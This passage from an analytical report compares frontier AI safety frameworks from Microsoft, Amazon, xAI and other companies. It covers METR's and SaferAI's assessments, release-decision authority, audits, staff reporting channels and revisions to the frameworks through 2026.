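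METR raised a similar concern about automated AI research. It examined the model's attempts at six research-engineering tasks and found that every solution either didn't work or fell well short of the reference solution. It agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold, and saw no sign that refusals had lowered its performance on these tasks. But filters had been active during separate simulated scenarios, so METR recommended repeating some of those tests with the safeguards disabled, to check whether they had made the model seem less capable than it was.

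*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports that this later model had also gained substantial knowledge of CBRN and cybersecurity, but Amazon again judged that it had not crossed a threshold.

### Scoring the frameworks on 65 criteria

METR's marks don't capture most of these differences in precision. Stelling and colleagues, working at SaferAI, tried to measure them by scoring the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted areas. A firm commitment scores higher than a statement that a company "may" do something.

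| Area | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 11% | 22% | 26% | 32% | 22% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 13% | 16% | 21% | 21% | 28% | 21% |
| Treating risks | 28% | 23% | 5% | 41% | 38% | 27% |
| Governance | 25% | 21% | 16% | 49% | 35% | 12% |
| Overall | 18% | 18% | 16% | 34% | 33% | 20% |

The three newcomers rank in roughly the same order as in METR's count, which has nine elements for Microsoft, eight for Amazon and five for xAI. The gaps are very different, with Microsoft and Amazon tied and xAI only two points behind. xAI does better than both at identifying and analysing risks, partly because it published the steps towards a biological weapon and put numbers on the catastrophes it wants to prevent. It loses that lead on treating risks, which includes security and safeguards.

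The match is weaker still across all twelve companies. Nvidia has three of METR's elements and Magic has seven, yet Stelling and colleagues give Nvidia 16% and Magic 11%. Some of the disagreement arises because METR's March count used xAI's draft and version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, while Stelling and colleagues scored later versions.

The percentages also look more exact than they are. Stelling and colleagues scored only the published frameworks, so a company with good internal practices and a vague document gets a low score. They checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a company could earn credit for a threshold that is far too high. They also acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement, and publish their reasons for each score so that others can disagree.

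The scores can depend heavily on judgement. For example, xAI received 50% for its policy on halting development, the same as Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, because it says it "may" temporarily shut down a system in an emergency. Microsoft received 25% or less, although it promises outright to pause development.

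## Who decides, who checks and how the frameworks are revised

Thresholds and safeguards depend on the people who apply them, often while colleagues are waiting to launch a product. Microsoft and Amazon both say who approves the release of a model with dangerous abilities, but xAI did not in its February draft.

### How each company decides on a release

Microsoft first screens a model by testing general abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. If the model shows frontier abilities, testers assess it in more depth and rate its risk. If the rating is high or critical, Microsoft adds safeguards and rates the model again. The executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates, receive the documentation and a recommendation to deploy. The recommendation must argue that the risk is now low or medium, that the model's marginal benefits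 outweigh any remaining risk, and that the mitigations and documentation allow a secure release.

Microsoft's officers or their delegates make the final decision. They must also judge whether the recommendation rests on a good-faith attempt to find the limits of the model's abilities, which is useful because a low rating means little if the testers didn't try hard. Microsoft considers benefits as an additional requirement, so a model still rated high risk after mitigation fails however useful it is. xAI's draft, by contrast, lets expected benefits outweigh a bad benchmark result.

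Microsoft doesn't say who writes the recommendation or who may act as a delegate, so its framework allows an officer to hand the decision to someone close to the team that wants to launch the model.

Amazon reviews every frontier model's evaluation results during its launch process, but it requires a report to senior leadership only when a result exceeds a Critical Capability Threshold. The testing team then reports to the senior vice president for the model development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders review the plan for reducing the risk, including how Amazon will assess whether the safety measures work, and must approve them before deployment. They also review the safeguards evaluation before making a "go/no-go decision".

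Of the three recipients, the senior vice president responsible for the model has the most to lose from a delay, while the security chief and the lawyers have more reason to be cautious. Amazon doesn't say who decides if they disagree, or whether any of them can block a release alone.

A more serious weakness is that Amazon's rule requires a report to senior leadership only if someone concludes that the model crossed a threshold, and the thresholds leave a lot of room for interpretation. Amazon decided that neither Nova Premier nor Nova 2.0 Lite had crossed one, so the rule didn't require a report on either model, though senior leaders may have seen the results anyway. Microsoft's officers appear to receive the documentation on any model that went through the deeper assessment, whatever its first rating.

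xAI's draft has a section called "Deployment Decisions" that doesn't identify anyone who makes them. It is mostly about offering different features to different users. For example, xAI could reserve the full abilities of a future Grok for trusted partners and government agencies.

The older frameworks, as METR quoted them in March 2025, all name a person or body with authority. OpenAI has the most layers. A Preparedness team monitors risks, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership decides, and the board can overrule the leadership. Anthropic's chief executive decides with a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member whose job is to reduce catastrophic risk. Google DeepMind's internal councils approve the response when a model reaches a threshold. Microsoft mentions board oversight but doesn't say that the board can reverse a release, and Amazon doesn't mention its board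 in its framework's governance section.

### Who checks the decision

The table compares the checks in early 2025, using the newcomers' own texts and METR's excerpts from the older frameworks. "Outside review" means that an outsider checks the company's conduct or reported results. It doesn't include hiring outsiders to test a model.

| Check | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI (draft) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
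|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal oversight | Internal audit, board | Company-wide responsible AI programme | Review of its own compliance | Regular compliance reviews | Safety Advisory Group, board | AGI Safety Council |
| Anonymous reporting by staff | Yes | None stated | Yes | Yes | None quoted | None quoted |
| Outside review | None | None | None promised | About once a year, on procedure | Audits of results, no fixed schedule | None quoted |

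Microsoft calls its internal audit independent, which normally means independent of the team being audited, since internal auditors still work for the company. Microsoft doesn't say how often the auditors review the framework, whether they examine test results or only paperwork, or whether anyone outside the company sees their findings. Employees can report concerns about the framework anonymously and with protection from retaliation. This could catch problems that an audit misses, because the people running the tests would be the first to know if someone cut a test short.

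Amazon's governance section includes no audit or reporting channel for staff. The nearest equivalent is in a security appendix, where Amazon describes a culture of "see something, say something" and "no blame". Those principles apply to security across the company, and Amazon doesn't connect them to the thresholds or release decisions.

METR notes in a footnote that some companies may cover parts of accountability, such as internal governance, in separate policies. This probably applies to Amazon, since a listed company of its size almost certainly has internal auditors and a way for staff to complain. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*, published in October 2025, describes a central Responsible AI Governance team that coordinates policy reviews and compliance, and other teams that assess whether the people building AI systems meet the company's requirements. So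 Amazon has more oversight than its framework shows, but outsiders still can't tell whether anyone checks how it applies its Critical Capability Thresholds.

Microsoft and Amazon both promise to publish something about their evaluations. Microsoft will share a model's abilities and limitations, the relevant evaluations and its risk rating, but will withhold details that could create security risks or are commercially sensitive. Amazon will publish "information about the frontier model evaluation" when it launches a model. Microsoft's promise is more useful because outsiders can compare the risk rating with what the model turns out to do. A single paragraph could satisfy Amazon's wording, although its report on Nova Premier went far beyond that. Both companies choose what to include, so readers can question the published results but may not know about missing ones.

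An outside reviewer with access to internal records could look for those omissions. Anthropic planned to commission a third-party review about once a year of whether it had followed the main procedures in its policy. The review would cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so Anthropic could pass even if it had misjudged its test results. OpenAI planned to have independent auditors reproduce its findings or review its methods, and also examine its mitigations. But it set no schedule and left the timing to its Safety Advisory Group, leadership or board.

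These were plans, and Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet reviewed a policy like its own in this way. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* still credited Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits.

Microsoft and Amazon promise neither kind of review. For testing, Microsoft brings in external experts "as appropriate", and Amazon works with specialist firms and academics. In its October report, Amazon describes the work of Nemesys Insights and METR on Nova Premier as "independent verification". Both assessed the model, but Amazon doesn't claim that either checked whether Amazon had followed its framework or reviewed the decision to launch. METR was also not a complete outsider, because it had commented on the framework while Amazon was developing it.

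METR quotes no promise of an outside audit from Microsoft, Amazon or Google DeepMind. On this point, Microsoft and Amazon lag behind two of the three older frameworks, those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Whether METR should have listed xAI under accountability

In March 2025, METR listed every company except xAI and Nvidia under accountability, ten in all, though xAI's draft has several provisions on the subject. xAI intends to appoint risk owners and suggests one each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It explicitly says it will let employees report breaches of the framework anonymously and protect them from retaliation. That is about as much as Microsoft offers and more than Amazon does. Staff can also warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety.

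The draft also has a fairly detailed plan for incidents. xAI would alert law enforcement, shut down a dangerous system and cut off the user accounts involved. It would then examine what went wrong, including systemic causes such as a poor safety culture, and use the findings to change its risk management.

Outside review is the weakest part of xAI's arrangements. xAI says it "may" publish information on its compliance, benchmark results, internal use of AI and surveys of employees' expectations, and that it may give unredacted versions to outside testers or government agencies. It does not assign any outsider to check whether it complies.

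METR's definition requires an intention to set up both internal and external oversight, and METR counts openness towards the public as external. A strict reading could exclude xAI because its "may" is too weak to be an intention, but it would also exclude Naver. The passage METR quotes from Naver describes only internal oversight: a centre for discussing risks, a working group that decides which risks to raise, and a board that makes the final decision.

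Naver's passage names a final decision-maker, which xAI's draft does not. At Cohere, the chief scientist decides whether a product is ready, and at Meta, a leadership team approves releases. METR may have looked for a final decision-maker, which would make leaving xAI out reasonable, but its definition doesn't mention one. Under the definition as written, xAI qualified at least as well as Naver, and METR was too harsh. METR did list xAI in December, based on a passage about risk owners that had barely changed.

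An entry in March would have been fairer to xAI, but it could have misled readers. A risk owner is responsible for "proactively mitigating" a danger, but xAI doesn't say that this person can stop a release.

### Promises to revise, and what followed

Microsoft promised to hold "an explicit discussion" every six months on how to improve its framework, and to have its Chief Responsible AI Officer review any changes before adopting them. The change log dates the first version to "[8] February 2025" (brackets in the original), so the first discussion was due around August. The discussion is internal, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft held it.

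Microsoft published the next version of its framework in February 2026. It now promises a discussion at least every twelve months, instead of every six. According to the change log, Microsoft adjusted the schedule to match its regulatory obligations, and it cites the European Union's code of practice and laws in California and New York. Microsoft had apparently promised more than the rules required and then cut back. The loss may be smaller than it seems, because a regulator can enforce a yearly duty, while nobody outside the company could check the six-monthly discussions.

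Microsoft also relaxed its rule on repeating the deeper assessment of a model. In 2025, it promised to repeat the assessment at least every six months. It now does so when a deployed model's risks change materially, for example because customers become able to fine-tune it. Microsoft still runs the shorter screening tests every six months.

Other changes make the framework stronger. Microsoft now promises to publish all material revisions within 30 days of adopting them, rather than only "where appropriate". It also says it engages qualified third parties in evaluations, by giving them access to the model or having them review its internal tests. Internal experts who are independent of the development team decide when to involve third parties, and Microsoft discloses the third parties' role "where applicable". This gives outsiders more access to the evidence, but Microsoft still doesn't ask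 them to check whether it followed the framework. Microsoft has not changed the release procedure, which still allows the decision to be delegated.

Amazon promised to revisit its framework at least annually and to update it "as necessary", as well as after significant technological developments. If it reviews the text and decides no change is needed, it can keep this promise without publishing anything. No later version of Amazon's framework has been found.

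xAI's promise was the easiest to check. It planned to release an updated version within three months, which meant by 10 May 2025 counting from the first draft, or by 20 May counting from the second. The next known version is dated 20 August 2025, three months after the later deadline. METR had listed xAI under updating because of this promise, although xAI didn't say who would propose or approve changes.

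### Governance in xAI's later versions

In the August version, xAI replaced the deadline with a plan to "continuously review and adjust" the framework. It kept anonymous reporting for employees and the option of giving outsiders unredacted information. xAI now described appointing risk owners as its practice, but no longer specified which areas they covered. It still didn't say who decided on a release.

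xAI also changed its guidance on release decisions. It dropped the draft's rule that safeguards are adequate only if scores stay within the thresholds. Instead, it wrote that it would "balance various factors", and that the need for some safeguards might depend on benchmark results. It did narrow its example of a risky cyber model worth releasing, which would now go only to "certain trusted parties".

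xAI said the version of its framework dated 30 December 2025 complies with California's new law on frontier AI. This version gave xAI's risk owners more duties, including watching for serious incidents and carrying out "periodic audits to enforce framework implementation". xAI had not previously assigned anyone to enforce the framework. But the risk owners are also responsible for reducing the risks, so they would be auditing their own work. Microsoft's separate internal auditors should avoid this problem. xAI also added pre-deployment reviews of benchmark results and how well the safeguards work. Before using a model widely inside the company, it would also review dangers such as the model evading oversight. xAI didn't say who carries out these reviews.

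The version in effect since 30 June 2026 contains xAI's firmest promise so far, which is to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if xAI determines that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Unlike the February draft, this covers development, and there is no longer an exception for models whose benefits outweigh their risks. But the promise is hard to check, because xAI has also removed the two numerical limits from August 2025 and doesn't define the "risk tiers" it refers to. Outsiders can't work out which results would stop a release, and they still don't know who would make the decision.

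xAI's governance section is now two sentences long. xAI says it maintains structures designed to meet legal requirements, and that legal and compliance reviews ensure its risk management follows the framework. This is arguably better than having risk owners audit themselves if the reviewers are separate from them, but xAI doesn't say whether they are. The earlier passages on third-party review and on protecting employees from retaliation are gone. Staff can still escalate incidents, and xAI says its monitoring of released models may include anonymous reporting channels. xAI may have moved the retaliation protections into a separate policy, a possibility METR raised in its footnote.

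xAI makes firmer commitments on incidents than in the previous two versions of its framework, which listed only steps that it "may" take. It now says it will investigate the causes and effects of a serious incident, act to contain it if necessary, and report it to the authorities within the legal deadline when the law requires it. It still says only that it "may" cut off user accounts, shut down a dangerous system or hold a review afterwards.

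The Future of Life Institute wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, "genuinely independent audits" and "clear decision authority". All three criticisms apply to xAI's June text. Microsoft's 2026 framework is better on decision authority because it gives executive officers the final say, but the only audit it promises is still internal.
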